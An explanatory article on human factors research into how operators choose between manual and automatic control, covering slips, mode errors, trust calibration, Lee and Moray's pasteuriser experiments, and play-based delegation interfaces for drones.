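# How operators choose between manual and automatic control, and what happens when a routine is used in the wrong situation

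## The decisions an operator makes, and the ways they go wrong

Many machines, such as aircraft, chemical plants and cars, run under manual control some of the time and automatic control the rest. Somebody has to decide which to use, and decide again whenever conditions change. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have examined these decisions for decades, mostly because of what happens when they go wrong.

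Cruise control, for example, holds the speed a driver sets on the motorway until the driver brakes or turns it off. Suppose the driver takes an exit with cruise control still on. The exit road bends and ends at a junction, and the car enters the bend at 110 kilometres an hour. The system is working correctly, but the driver chose that speed for the motorway.

An operator makes three decisions. The first is which routine to start, where a *routine* is a ready-made sequence of actions that runs with little further thought or instruction. Cruise control at 110 was a sound choice on an open motorway. The second is when to switch. Braking at the top of the exit road would have been early enough, but braking in the bend may be too late. The third is whether the running routine still fits the situation. This decision is the easiest to miss because nothing forces the driver to make it. The driver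 has to press a button or pedal to start or stop cruise control, but can leave it on without doing anything, and so can get this decision wrong without ever having considered it.

### Supervisory control

Engineers call this kind of work *supervisory control*. A person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in when needed. The wiki article *Supervisory control* quotes a stricter definition from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who helped to introduce the concept in the 1970s. In his definition, one or more people program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop. Closing the loop means measuring the result of one action and using it to correct the next. Cruise control does this by repeatedly comparing the car's speed with the set speed and adjusting the engine, without the driver's help.

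In a text on the website of the HFES, a professional society for human factors, Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into six functions: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. On the motorway, planning and programming mean choosing cruise control and setting a speed, monitoring and diagnosing mean checking whether it suits the situation, and intervening means switching back to manual control. A driver who hands over the accelerator therefore takes on several other jobs, most of which involve long periods when nothing happens. Sheridan acknowledges that the list does not determine what the person's role should be in a particular setting, and that no single model covers all six functions.

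### Skills, rules and knowledge

People do some of this work with hardly a thought and some of it with great effort. Jens Rasmussen's *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) distinguished three levels of behaviour that became standard in the field. Rasmussen worked at a Danish atomic energy laboratory, where he had designed a reactor control room and studied how technicians traced faults in electronic circuits, according to Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026).

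*Skill-based* behaviour starts with an intention and then runs without conscious control. Rasmussen's example is riding a bicycle. The rider may think "careful, the road is slippery", which adjusts her whole performance, but she does not decide on each movement and could not explain how she keeps her balance. *Rule-based* behaviour follows a stored rule or procedure in a familiar situation, as a cook follows a recipe. The rule may come from the person's own past successes, somebody else's instructions or earlier problem-solving, and the person can usually state it. *Knowledge-based* behaviour is needed when no stored rule fits the situation. A driver trying to work out why the cruise control surges and sags on a mountain road has to form an explicit goal, think of possible plans and test them, either by trying them or by predicting their effects from a mental model of how the car works.

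An operator can use all of these levels within a minute. The same driver steers by skill, sets the cruise control by rule and puzzles over the surging. Rasmussen also thought the boundary between skill and rule was indistinct, because it shifts with a person's training and attention.

In Rasmussen's account, a person working at the rule-based level often never states the goal, because the situation itself triggers the rule. The person has kept the rule because it worked on earlier occasions. Checking whether a rule is moving things towards the goal while it runs requires some understanding of how the system behaves. Rasmussen treats that check as a separate activity, which may go on at the same time at the knowledge-based level. A person can therefore carry out a rule faultlessly without checking whether it is achieving the goal.

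He drew a related distinction between ways of reading an instrument. A reading serves as a *sign* when it sets off or modifies a stored action, and as a *symbol* when it supports reasoning about how the system works. The same dial can serve as either, depending on the reader's intentions and expectations. A driver who sees 110 on the speedometer and thinks "as set" is using the reading as a sign, while one who relates it to the curve ahead is using it as a symbol.

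### Slips, mistakes and strong habits

*Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) distinguishes two kinds of error. A *slip* is an action the person did not intend, and a *mistake* is an action that went as intended but followed from a bad intention or plan. *Understanding adverse events* (Reason, 1995) describes slips as failures of execution and mistakes as failures of planning, and groups slips with *lapses*, which are failures of memory.

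Medicine provides clear examples, several of them from Reason's chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*. A physician who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip. One who uses the wrong formula to adjust a drug for a patient with kidney trouble has made a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who makes no adjustment because they don't know that kidney disease calls for one has made a knowledge-based mistake. According to a Flight Safety Foundation article, Reason adopted these levels from Rasmussen and considered mistakes much harder to detect than slips. Norman's account of detection suggests that this is because people catch a slip by noticing a discrepancy between what they meant to do and what they did. In a mistake the two match, so the person may not notice anything wrong until they see the outcome.

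Norman also proposed a mechanism for slips. In his theory, skilled actions are controlled by *schemas*, organised units of memory that each direct part of the sequence. The intention is the topmost schema, and it activates others below it. A schema takes effect when it is active enough and the situation matches its triggering conditions well enough. The match need not be exact, and it can be looser when the schema is highly active. Norman gives the example of a driver who plans to stop at the fish store on the way home from the university. The route to the store is almost identical to the well-learned route home, so it exists in memory only as a deviation from that route. If the schema for the deviation is not active enough at the turning, the driver goes past it and arrives "home, fishless". Norman calls this a *capture error*, because a familiar habit has captured the action.

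Norman based his categories on roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection. Many are people's reports of their own behaviour, and he grants that a slip usually has several causes and often fits more than one category. The incidents are good evidence that such errors happen and take recurring forms, but weaker evidence for schemas and activation levels, because nobody involved observed these.

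Reason calls the wider pattern *strong but wrong*, meaning that a frequently used routine displaces the one the situation needs. The Josie King Foundation's *Types of Errors*, a guide for health workers, explains it as behaviour that fits past practice instead of current circumstances, and adds that such behaviour is hard to overcome when it has served people well. The pattern occurs in both slips and mistakes. Reason calls the slips strong habit intrusions and estimates that they make up about 40 per cent of all absent-minded slips. They are likely when a new goal demands a departure from an established routine, as in the fish store example, or when changed local conditions require a modification of it, as in the motorway exit example.

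Mistakes can follow the same pattern when someone applies a good rule in the wrong situation. Reason's example is a family doctor who misses meningitis in a feverish child during a flu epidemic. The doctor does what he intends, and his rule that a feverish child has flu may have been right for every other feverish child that week. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* lists "rule strength" among the sources of such errors in Reason's 1990 taxonomy, along with "first exceptions", the first times a person meets a case that a reliable rule does not cover.

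Reason argues that people follow a strong routine even when it is wrong because, when attention, memory or knowledge is missing, they fall back on a response that is frequent, familiar and roughly right for the context. He regards this as a sensible way to guess. If so, telling operators to be careful will achieve rather little, since the tendency that causes these errors also produces most of their competent work.

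### Modes and mode errors

Some errors are partly the fault of the equipment. A *mode* is a state of a system that determines what it does and how it interprets the operator's inputs. A *mode error* is an action that would be right in the mode the operator believes is active but is wrong in the mode that is active. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) compares the modes of aircraft electronics to those of a universal remote control, where pressing the power button to start the DVD player turns off the television if the remote is in television mode. A driver can make the same kind of error by forgetting that cruise control is on and easing off the accelerator to slow down. This would work in manual driving, but under cruise control the car keeps its speed.

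Norman took the name "mode error" from early text editors, which had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, a user who typed the word "edit" while in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and then the means of undoing the damage. Norman classed mode errors as slips, though they don't quite fit the category, because by his own account the intention, the choice of action and its execution are all correct, and the error is in how the person classified the situation. A mode error is therefore similar to the doctor's misapplied rule, except that the overlooked fact is the state of a machine.

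Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, argue that mode error is a joint failure of person and machine, in which the user loses track of the mode and the device responds to the same input differently depending on the mode. On this view, a designer can prevent the error by making the active mode obvious or by reducing the number of modes. Woods and colleagues also argue more broadly that "human error" is not a well-defined category of performance, and that people attribute error after the fact, when they already know the outcome. This objection is strong against treating "slip" or "mistake" as the end of an investigation, but weaker against using the terms to describe where an action did not fit the situation.

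Designers add modes because each one suits different circumstances. Sarter and Woods write in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that this flexibility requires the supervisor to know more about the system, choose the mode that suits the situation and keep track of which one is active. Keeping track is even harder in airliners, because their automation can change modes without any immediate command from the pilot.

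### Relying on automation too much or too little

Slips, mistakes and mode errors concern single actions. A different set of terms describes how people use automation over a longer period. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, define four:

- *Use* is the voluntary activation or disengagement of automation, so turning a system off counts as use.
- *Misuse* is over-reliance on automation.
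- *Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation.
- *Abuse* is the decision of designers and managers to automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance.

Disuse commonly begins with false alarms, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of those to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches practically every fault but also sounds in 1 per cent of healthy cases. Over 10,000 checks, it will sound about 10 times for a real fault and about 100 times when there is none. An operator may understandably learn to ignore it, and so disuse a fairly accurate device. Abuse arises when engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, so that the operator's job is a by-product of the design. Parasuraman and Riley hold that such arrangements promote both misuse and disuse.

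Misuse, they write, can lead to "failures of monitoring or decision biases". These outcomes correspond to *complacency* and *automation bias*, two terms that people often confuse. Complacency is too little checking, over time, of automation that has usually worked, so that a change goes unnoticed. A driver who stops glancing at the speedometer because cruise control has held its speed all morning is complacent. Automation bias is the tendency, at a point of decision, to accept an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. A driver shows it by leaving the motorway because the navigation system recommends it, without reading the road signs. The two can occur together, but a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. For example, a brighter speed display might help the first driver but would not make the second read the signs.

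Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, distinguish trust from reliance, so it may be wrong to say that all of these people trust the machine too much. They define *trust* as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person to achieve a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. *Reliance* is behaviour, what the person does in using or following the automation. Beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes an intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to reliance only if circumstances allow. A driver may trust cruise control completely but leave it off because the exit is a kilometre away and setting it is not worth the trouble. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance, and one formula for choosing automatic control weighs self-confidence against trust. An observer who sees only that an operator switched the automation on therefore cannot tell how far the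 operator trusts it. Reliance is also often a matter of degree, particularly where a system has many modes.

Lee and See call trust well *calibrated* when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. They also describe trust as more or less *specific*, depending on how far a person distinguishes between the system's functions and modes. The driver on the exit road may be right to trust cruise control to hold a speed reliably, but that is no reason to trust it to choose a speed for a bend, which it was never built to do.

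### The machine's routine and the person's

A *misapplied routine* runs as designed or as learned, but in a situation it does not fit. The routine can be a machine's, such as cruise control on the exit road, an autopilot mode or a robot's stored behaviour. It can also be a person's, as in the drive home past the fish store or the diagnosis of flu.

An operator has a better chance of stopping a wrong routine when a machine is running it than when the routine is their own. While the machine runs, the operator is free to notice the error, and a designer can help by adding a display that shows the active mode. A person's own routine has no such display, and it occupies the person who would have to notice the error. If the routine is a matter of skill, that person may also be unable to say what they are doing.

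Taking back control doesn't always correct a misapplied routine, because the person who takes over also acts from habit. For example, a driver who is used to a car with a clutch hires an automatic. On the exit road he realises that cruise control is still on, brakes with his right foot and, out of habit, stamps his left foot down where the clutch would be. His left foot hits the wide brake pedal, and the car stops abruptly in front of the traffic behind it.

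## Choosing automatic or manual control in a simulated pasteurisation plant

To learn what usually makes people switch between automatic and manual control, researchers need to observe many such choices under conditions they can vary, not just one driver on one exit road. John Lee and Neville Moray did this in the early 1990s with a computer simulation of a plant that pasteurised orange juice. They found that people tend to use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in their own manual skill, and often stay with the kind of control they are already using.

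### The plant and its faults

The simulated plant had two pumps and a heater, and an operator could run each by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, write that the 1992 experiment had 60 trials, including ten for training, over three days. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Participants rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial.

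Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) report in *A Framework of Automation Use* that participants gave the ratings at the end of each two-hour session rather than after each trial. They also summarise the 1994 work, in which participants rated their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. Ratings after each trial fit better with Lee and Moray's equations, which predict trust from one trial to the next.

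A fault was a mismatch between the setting and what the plant delivered. *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998) lists four average fault sizes: 15, 20, 30 and 35 per cent. With a 35 per cent fault, a pump set to 100 might run at about 65 or 135.

### Trust after a fault

Raeth and Reising wanted to predict how far military pilots would trust cockpit automation, and took Lee and Moray's equation for trust as their starting point. With its coefficients multiplied out, it reads:

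trust now = 0.57 × trust one trial ago − 0.74 × fault now + 0.296 × fault one trial ago + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × performance one trial ago

Trust runs from 1 to 10, the four fault sizes count as 1 to 4, and performance is a percentage of the best the system can do. Suppose the largest fault lasts for one trial and performance stays the same. Trust falls by 0.74 × 4, or almost 3 points, on that trial. On the next trial, 57 per cent of that loss carries over, about 1.7 points, but the term for the previous fault adds about 1.2. Trust is then about half a point below where it started, and the gap shrinks by 43 per cent with each further trial.

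Real faults also reduce performance, which prolongs their effect on trust. In his doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) found that a fault affected trust over several trials. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, add that trust in the automatic pump control did not recover fully when its reliability improved. The equation cannot represent this lasting loss, because trust in the equation returns to its old level once the fault is gone and performance is back to normal. It therefore probably describes the loss of trust better than its recovery.

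### Trust minus self-confidence

A person may distrust a controller and still use it, if they expect to do worse by hand. Lee and Moray's 1994 model therefore subtracts self-confidence from trust. In words, the equation that Raeth and Reising give for it is:

use of automation now = *a* × use of automation one trial ago + *b* × (trust − self-confidence) + *c* × individual bias + random variation

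Here *a*, *b* and *c* are weights, and individual bias is a person's general leaning towards or against automation. Only the difference between the two ratings matters, so an operator who rates trust at 7 and self-confidence at 5 has the same reason to use the automation as one who rates them at 4 and 2. Making a controller more reliable may therefore not change how much operators use it, if they still think they can do better themselves.

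According to Lee's dissertation, the model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the three automatic controllers. Some of this close fit comes from the term for previous use. If operators seldom change a setting, the last trial predicts the present one well, whatever they think of the automation. A further experiment with different faults produced similar results. The individual biases in the model also matched the operators' general attitudes to automation, so the bias term probably did more than absorb unexplained variation.

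Operators seldom used automatic control for only part of a trial, so their behaviour does not change in proportion to their ratings. Gao and Lee describe the relation with an S-shaped curve. In their simulations, which put trust and self-confidence on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, an operator whose trust equals their self-confidence uses automatic control about 61 per cent of the time. This rises to 88 per cent if trust is higher by 0.3 and falls to 25 per cent if it is lower by 0.3. When trust and self-confidence are nearly equal, a small change in either can therefore change what an operator does for a whole trial.

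### Staying with the current setting

The term for previous use represents *inertia*, the tendency to leave a setting alone. Dzindolet and colleagues report that Lee and Moray's participants rarely switched a subsystem between automatic and manual control during a session, even after it failed. Some of this inertia may have been sensible, because by Dzindolet and colleagues' account a subsystem failed periodically under either kind of control, which gave the operator no reason to switch.

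Faults that affect only one kind of control provide a better test. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found that operators switched to manual control when a fault made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic when a disturbance affected manual control. The others continued by hand even when this led to a catastrophic failure of the simulated plant. Engaging the automation took no more keystrokes than a manual command, so the effort of switching does not explain their persistence. Lee and Moray concluded that operators had a bias towards continuing by hand.

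Gao and Lee represent inertia with a threshold, which they set at 0.27. In their model, an operator using automation changes to manual only when self-confidence exceeds trust by that amount, and changes back only when trust exceeds self-confidence by the same amount. Two operators who both have trust of 0.6 and self-confidence of 0.7 can therefore behave differently. The gap of 0.1 is too small to make either of them switch, so one who started on automatic stays there and one who started on manual continues by hand.

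Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who ran a later version of the pasteuriser for 38 trials of four minutes each. Every trial began in automatic control. Faults affected either the automatic or the manual control and grew larger as the trials went on. The model accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variance in the four conditions. In one condition, removing the threshold reduced this to 6 per cent, because the simulated operators then switched back and forth within a trial, which real operators hardly ever did. Gao and Lee chose some of the model's values to fit these same data, and they acknowledge that a good fit is not a sufficient test. The comparison supports the idea of a threshold more than the specific value of 0.27.

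An operator might stay in manual control long after a fault in the automation has been repaired, because operators can judge many automatic pump and valve controllers only while the controllers are running. Someone who has switched one off after a fault will not find out that it now works. An air traffic controller, by contrast, can see how well a radar is working without acting on its information. In Gao and Lee's simulations, operators returned to repaired automation much more readily when they could observe it from manual control.

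The same problem affects self-confidence. Operators who leave everything to the automation get no new evidence about their own skill. In the later pasteuriser data, self-confidence rose considerably when people worked by hand during automation faults. Self-confidence is therefore both a cause and an effect of taking manual control.

### Spotting soldiers with an imperfect aid

Persisting with manual control would do little harm if operators usually outperformed the automation. Dzindolet and colleagues examined what people do when they have good information about which is better. Their participants, mostly students, viewed about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, for three-quarters of a second each. About half the photographs contained a soldier, camouflaged to varying degrees. The automated aid was a "contrast detector", which the experimenters described as a program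 that scanned each photograph for signs of a person.

In one experiment, participants saw the detector's answer before they decided. Depending on the group, the detector was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, and participants knew the figure. Whatever its reliability, their probability of error was 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues interpret this as more misuse than disuse. The detector's answers clearly influenced people, but the two error rates don't measure reliance alone. A participant could miss a well-hidden soldier regardless of the detector's answer, and some of the pictures the detector got wrong may have been hard for people too.

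In other experiments, participants gave their own answer before seeing the detector's. At the end they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's, earning 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials. Of those who had learned by then that the detector had performed far better than they had, 81 per cent still chose their own answers. In a related experiment by Moes and colleagues, which Dzindolet and colleagues also describe, 67 per cent of students chose to ignore an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

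Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the reversal to the order of events. Automation bias, in which advice replaces a person's own search, can occur only if the advice comes first. They call the evidence indirect, and the experiments also differed in the kind of choice they offered. Participants who saw the advice first could accept or reject it for each picture, while those who saw it afterwards had to choose one set of answers for all ten trials. Some people may dislike handing over a whole task more than taking advice.

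### Misjudging the aid and oneself

Dzindolet and colleagues offer an explanation similar to Lee and Moray's subtraction. People compare how reliable they think the aid is with how reliable they think they are, and both estimates can be wrong.

People tend to expect too much of an aid they have not yet used. Before starting, participants who knew that the detector was imperfect predicted on average that it would make about 14 errors in 200 pictures, or 93 per cent accuracy. Participants who expected advice from a previous participant predicted about 46 errors. People also overestimate themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues base this claim mostly on other research in social psychology, such as findings that people exaggerate their contribution to a group's work. In their own later experiment, feedback on the detector's superior performance reduced disuse, as one would expect if participants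 had overestimated themselves.

Most of these participants rejected the detector, even though high expectations of machines should lead people to rely on them too much. Experience probably changed their minds. Yang and colleagues tested 75 people on 40 memory problems with an automated adviser, and found that its failures lowered trust by more than its successes raised it. Even a good aid will repeatedly disappoint people who start out expecting it to be nearly perfect.

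Misjudgement cannot be the whole explanation, however, because many participants knew how their performance compared with the detector's. Asked to justify their choice, 23 per cent in one experiment wrote that they trusted the detector less than themselves. Others wrote that it would be fairer to earn coupons by their own performance. Among those whose detector had made about as many errors as they had, 71 per cent pointed out that relying on it would not earn them more. That would justify having no preference, but it doesn't explain why they preferred their own answers. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that choosing one's own answers gives a feeling of control.

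Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish three kinds of error. An operator makes an *appraisal error* by misjudging how useful the automatic or manual option is, and an *action error* by knowingly choosing the worse option. In a *recognition error*, the operator does not realise that there is a choice, such as a driver who has forgotten that cruise control is on. Feedback may correct an appraisal error, but it will do little for a student who knows that the detector is better and still wants to earn the coupons herself. Whether she has made an error depends on what she values.

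### When automatic control is worth using

To call any of these choices wrong, one needs a standard for the right one. Dzindolet and colleagues hold that a rational person relies on an aid when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses. Gao and Lee cite an analysis by Sheridan and Parasuraman that applies this idea to failure detection, comparing the expected value of leaving the task to the person with that of leaving it to the machine. For an operator who can switch, the rule is to use automation when, in the present situation:

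(probability of an automation error × cost of the error) + cost of monitoring < (probability of a manual error × cost of the error) + cost of doing the work by hand

An invented example shows why the words "in the present situation" matter. Suppose that 90 per cent of cases are ordinary and 10 per cent are unusual. The automation errs in 1 per cent of ordinary cases and 20 per cent of unusual ones, while the person errs in 5 per cent of both. All errors cost the same, and for the moment monitoring and manual work cost nothing. In 1,000 cases, the expected errors are:

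| How the operator chooses | Errors in 900 ordinary cases | Errors in 100 unusual cases | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always automatic | 9 | 20 | 29 | 2.9% |
| Always manual | 45 | 5 | 50 | 5% |
| Manual in all unusual cases and no others | 9 | 5 | 14 | 1.4% |
| Manual in 50% of unusual and 10% of ordinary cases | 12.6 | 12.5 | 25.1 | 2.51% |
| Manual in 20% of unusual and 20% of ordinary cases | 16.2 | 17 | 33.2 | 3.32% |

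The operator in the last row takes over from time to time, as a conscientious supervisor might, and makes more errors than one who always leaves the plant on automatic. Taking over lowers the chance of error by 15 percentage points in an unusual case and raises it by 4 in an ordinary one, but ordinary cases are nine times as common. Taking over therefore reduces errors overall only if the operator is more than 2.4 times as likely to do it in an unusual case as in an ordinary one. Encouraging operators to intervene more will not help unless they can tell the two kinds of case apart.

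Telling unusual cases from ordinary ones takes attention. Perfect switching prevents 15 errors per 1,000 cases compared with constant automatic control, so examining every case is worthwhile only if the effort per case is less than 1.5 per cent of the harm done by an error. Otherwise, the operator would do better to leave the automation on and accept the errors. For the operator in the fourth row, who recognises only half of the unusual cases, the limit is about 0.4 per cent.

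Monitoring automation takes attention away from any other tasks a person has. Dzindolet and colleagues describe a flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in which participants relied too much on an automated monitor only when they also had two manual tasks. Some of what looks like complacency may therefore be a reasonable use of limited attention. Distrust also takes up attention. In Lee's dissertation, operators checked automation more often when they did not trust it, which used up some of the attention it could have saved them.

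Lee and Moray's model describes how people choose, and it agrees with the expected-cost rule for how they should choose only if trust and self-confidence track the chances of error in the case at hand. In the example, the automation is right 97.1 per cent of the time overall and the person 95 per cent. An operator who knew both figures exactly and followed the difference would always choose automatic control, even in the unusual cases where the automation is four times as likely to err as the operator. Lee and See use the term *temporal specificity* for the degree to which trust follows moment-to-moment changes in what the automation can do. Without it, an operator whose trust is well calibrated on average can still let a misapplied routine run.

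### How well the model holds up

The pasteuriser experiments tested few people. Gao and Lee averaged the data of six participants for one comparison between their model and the ratings of trust and self-confidence. In another condition, the correlation for self-confidence was only 0.47, against 0.82 or more elsewhere. They trace much of the discrepancy to one participant whose self-confidence dropped sharply when a fault began. Because one person can affect the results this much, the exact weights in the equations are not very reliable. The general pattern, in which both ratings matter and operators tend to keep their current setting, has better support because it appeared in several experiments.

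Differences between people are also large. Dzindolet and colleagues report that some of Lee and Moray's participants were prone to use automatic control and others manual. Lee and See note that some people's trust changes a good deal with the automation's capability, while other people's hardly changes. A questionnaire may not identify the risky operators. In one study that Lee and See review, people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4 per cent of automation failures, while low scorers detected only 18.7 per cent. The model's bias term allows for such differences. The model can describe a known operator reasonably well, but is less useful for predicting a new one.

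Occupation also affects how much people rely on automation. Lee and See cite an experiment by Victor Riley in which pilots, who use automation every day, relied on it more than students did. Most of the evidence in this section comes from people without that experience. Raeth and Reising, who wanted a model for combat, note that the pasteuriser's operators were inexperienced and call the setting benign by comparison. They had to add a term for danger, and they shortened the time intervals from six minutes in the original data to twelve seconds. Their predictions for pilots are therefore an extrapolation, as they partly concede.

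The stakes in these laboratory experiments were low. Burning simulated orange juice had no real consequences, and participants in the soldier-spotting experiments could win at most five dollars in coupons. It is unclear whether higher stakes would make people rely more or less on automation. Dzindolet and colleagues predict that higher stakes would make people work harder and rely less on aids, and they mention interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems. But they also predict that larger rewards and penalties would have reduced disuse in their own experiments, which is hard to reconcile with the first prediction. Riley's experiments, as Raeth and Reising report them, suggest that risk reduces reliance mainly after automation has proved unreliable.

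### Measuring appropriate reliance on AI advice

An operator of the pasteuriser hands over control, but a person who consults an AI system, such as a doctor examining a scan, often receives only advice. Researchers can measure reliance on advice quite precisely if the person answers both before and after seeing it. Yang and colleagues used this design and sorted each trial by whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were each right.

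The informative trials are those in which the person and the adviser disagree. On these trials, *appropriate reliance* means changing a wrong answer after correct advice and keeping a correct answer after wrong advice. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the adviser is right in 60 of 100 disagreements. Anna accepts 45 of the 60 correct recommendations and 10 of the 40 wrong ones, so she is right 75 times. Ben also accepts 55 recommendations but chooses them at random. On average he would be right about 51 times, fewer than the 60 he would get by always accepting. A study that reported only how often people accepted advice would find no difference between Anna and Ben.

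These measures share a weakness because they score each decision by its outcome. If an adviser is right nine times in ten and users cannot tell when it is wrong, always accepting its advice is correct under the expected-cost rule, yet accepting the wrong advice counts as over-reliance. Users also judge advice by its outcome. Yang and colleagues found that an adviser's error lowered trust more when the final answer was also wrong, although the advice was equally bad either way.

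Their results support part of Lee and Moray's account. Correct advice raised trust more when the participant's own first answer had been wrong, and wrong advice lowered trust slightly more when that answer had been right. People evidently judge an adviser against their own performance. But the experiment mainly measured changes in trust, so it does not show that trust minus self-confidence predicts whether a person will accept a recommendation.

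*The Interplay Between Driver Dynamic Trust and Their Self-Confidence in Monitoring Automation* (2025) extends the question to cars. It examines drivers' moment-to-moment trust alongside their confidence in monitoring the vehicle. Confidence in monitoring differs from confidence in manual skill and may have the opposite effect. Drivers who are sure of their own steering have a reason to switch the automation off, while those who are sure they would notice a failure in time have a reason to leave it on. A link between trust and confidence in monitoring would therefore not confirm Lee and Moray's model, which is about people's confidence in doing the job by hand.

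## Calling plays for drones, including plays that do not fit

Operators of the simulated pasteuriser could run each pump by hand or leave it to a controller. Someone in charge of several drones has many more options, such as steering each aircraft from point to point, ordering one to photograph a bridge, or handing a whole mission to a planning program. Christopher Miller, of the research company Smart Information Flow Technologies, and his colleagues designed an interface called Playbook that lets an operator move between these options. In experiments, operators with Playbook coped better than one might expect when an event fitted none of the stored routines.

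### What a play specifies

The idea of calling plays comes from team sports. *Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014) uses the example of the "Hail Mary" pass in American football, in which many players run as far down the field as they can and the quarterback throws the ball to one of them. The number of runners, their paths and the timing of the throw can vary, but a running play is not a Hail Mary, no matter how much ground it gains.

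A *play* is a named, partly specified plan with a goal and a limited set of methods for reaching it. A captain who calls a play without further instructions lets the players use any method in the set. The captain can also narrow the set, for example by telling four players which paths to run, or build a new play from it, such as a fake pass followed by a run. Each extra instruction takes time, so the captain can decide how much precision is worth the delay.

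Playbook stores each play as a hierarchy of tasks. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) describes a play named Overfly, which sends an aircraft to photograph a target. Its subtasks include getting an aircraft into the air, flying to the target and taking the pictures. Flying to the target is itself divided into several flights from one waypoint to the next. An operator can command Overfly as a whole, command the subtasks one by one, or set every waypoint. The operator can therefore hand over control at any level of the hierarchy, rather than choosing only between manual and automatic.

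### Calling a play

Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, describes a prototype for planning the missions of combat drones from the ground. An operator uses it as follows:

1. Choose one of three types of mission, such as "Airfield Denial", an attack that stops an enemy from using an airfield.
2. Mark four places on a map: the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point.
3. Choose the aircraft, or leave that to the planning program.
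4. If desired, open any part of the plan and add detail. For the flight to the target area, a menu offers flying in formation or dispersed, as well as limits on altitude at take-off.
5. Press "Finish Plan". The planning program fills in whatever is still open, or reports that it cannot find a workable plan, for example because the targets are too far away for the fuel on board.

By Miller's count, an operator can produce a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections. A separate program makes small adjustments during the flight.

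The planning program's report in the last step guards against impossible plays, but not pointless ones. Miller lists five things a supervisor can give a subordinate: a goal, a plan, things to avoid, things to include, and a policy that ranks possible outcomes. A subordinate with a goal must reach it by any available means or report failure. A subordinate with a plan must carry it out "regardless of outcome", or report that this is impossible. The prototype accepted plans and things to include, but not goals. If an operator had called Airfield Denial against an airfield that the enemy had already abandoned, the planning program would have reported no problem, because the aircraft could still fly the mission.

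Miller wanted later versions to keep checking during a mission whether the plan could still achieve its purpose despite headwinds, equipment failures or enemy action. Such checks would catch some misapplied plays, but only if the system could detect what had changed and its designers had foreseen that the change would matter.

### Adaptable and adaptive automation

Playbook is an example of *adaptable* automation, in which the person decides when to switch and how much to hand over. In *adaptive* automation, the system makes those decisions; for example, it might take over some of an operator's tasks when it calculates that the operator is overloaded, and give them back later.

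One argument for adaptive automation is that overloaded operators have the least time to decide what to hand over. Another is that adaptable automation helps only people who switch to it when they need it, and the pasteuriser's operators tended to stay in the mode they were already using. DroneLife describes a design, from a November 2025 article in the *International Journal of Industrial Ergonomics*, that would reallocate tasks according to the operator's fatigue and the hazards of the flight. A tired operator would do less routine monitoring, while a fresh one in a complex environment would regain control.

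*Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload* (Freedy, Weltman and colleagues, 2007) gives the main argument against systems that adapt without the user's approval or knowledge, which is that the drawbacks of their unpredictability may outweigh the benefits of the automation. A car that turned on cruise control whenever its driver seemed tired would make mode errors more likely. An adaptive system also has to measure fatigue or workload correctly. If it classifies a calm user as tired, it takes work away from someone who was managing well.

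Miller and Parasuraman argue in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* that delegating to automation the way people delegate to one another can avoid many of these problems. An operator who has just called a play at least knows that it is running. But calling plays also takes work, and the case for adaptable automation depends partly on how much work it adds.

### Capturing a flag with up to eight robots

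In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a simple form of Playbook in RoboFlag, a simulated game. Participants supervised up to eight robots and tried to capture the flag of an opponent with the same number of robots. Depending on the interface, they could call plays, set waypoints by hand, or do both.

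In the first experiment, the opponent was unpredictably offensive or defensive. This is a suitable test because a plan that works against a defender may leave the flag unguarded against an attacker, so the operator has to choose again when the opponent's behaviour becomes clear. The delegation interface raised the proportion of successful missions and shortened the time they took.

The second experiment compared the kinds of control more directly. Participants performed best when they could use both plays and waypoints, but they also reported a slightly higher workload. This suggests that plays and manual control complement each other, and that having to choose between them takes some effort.

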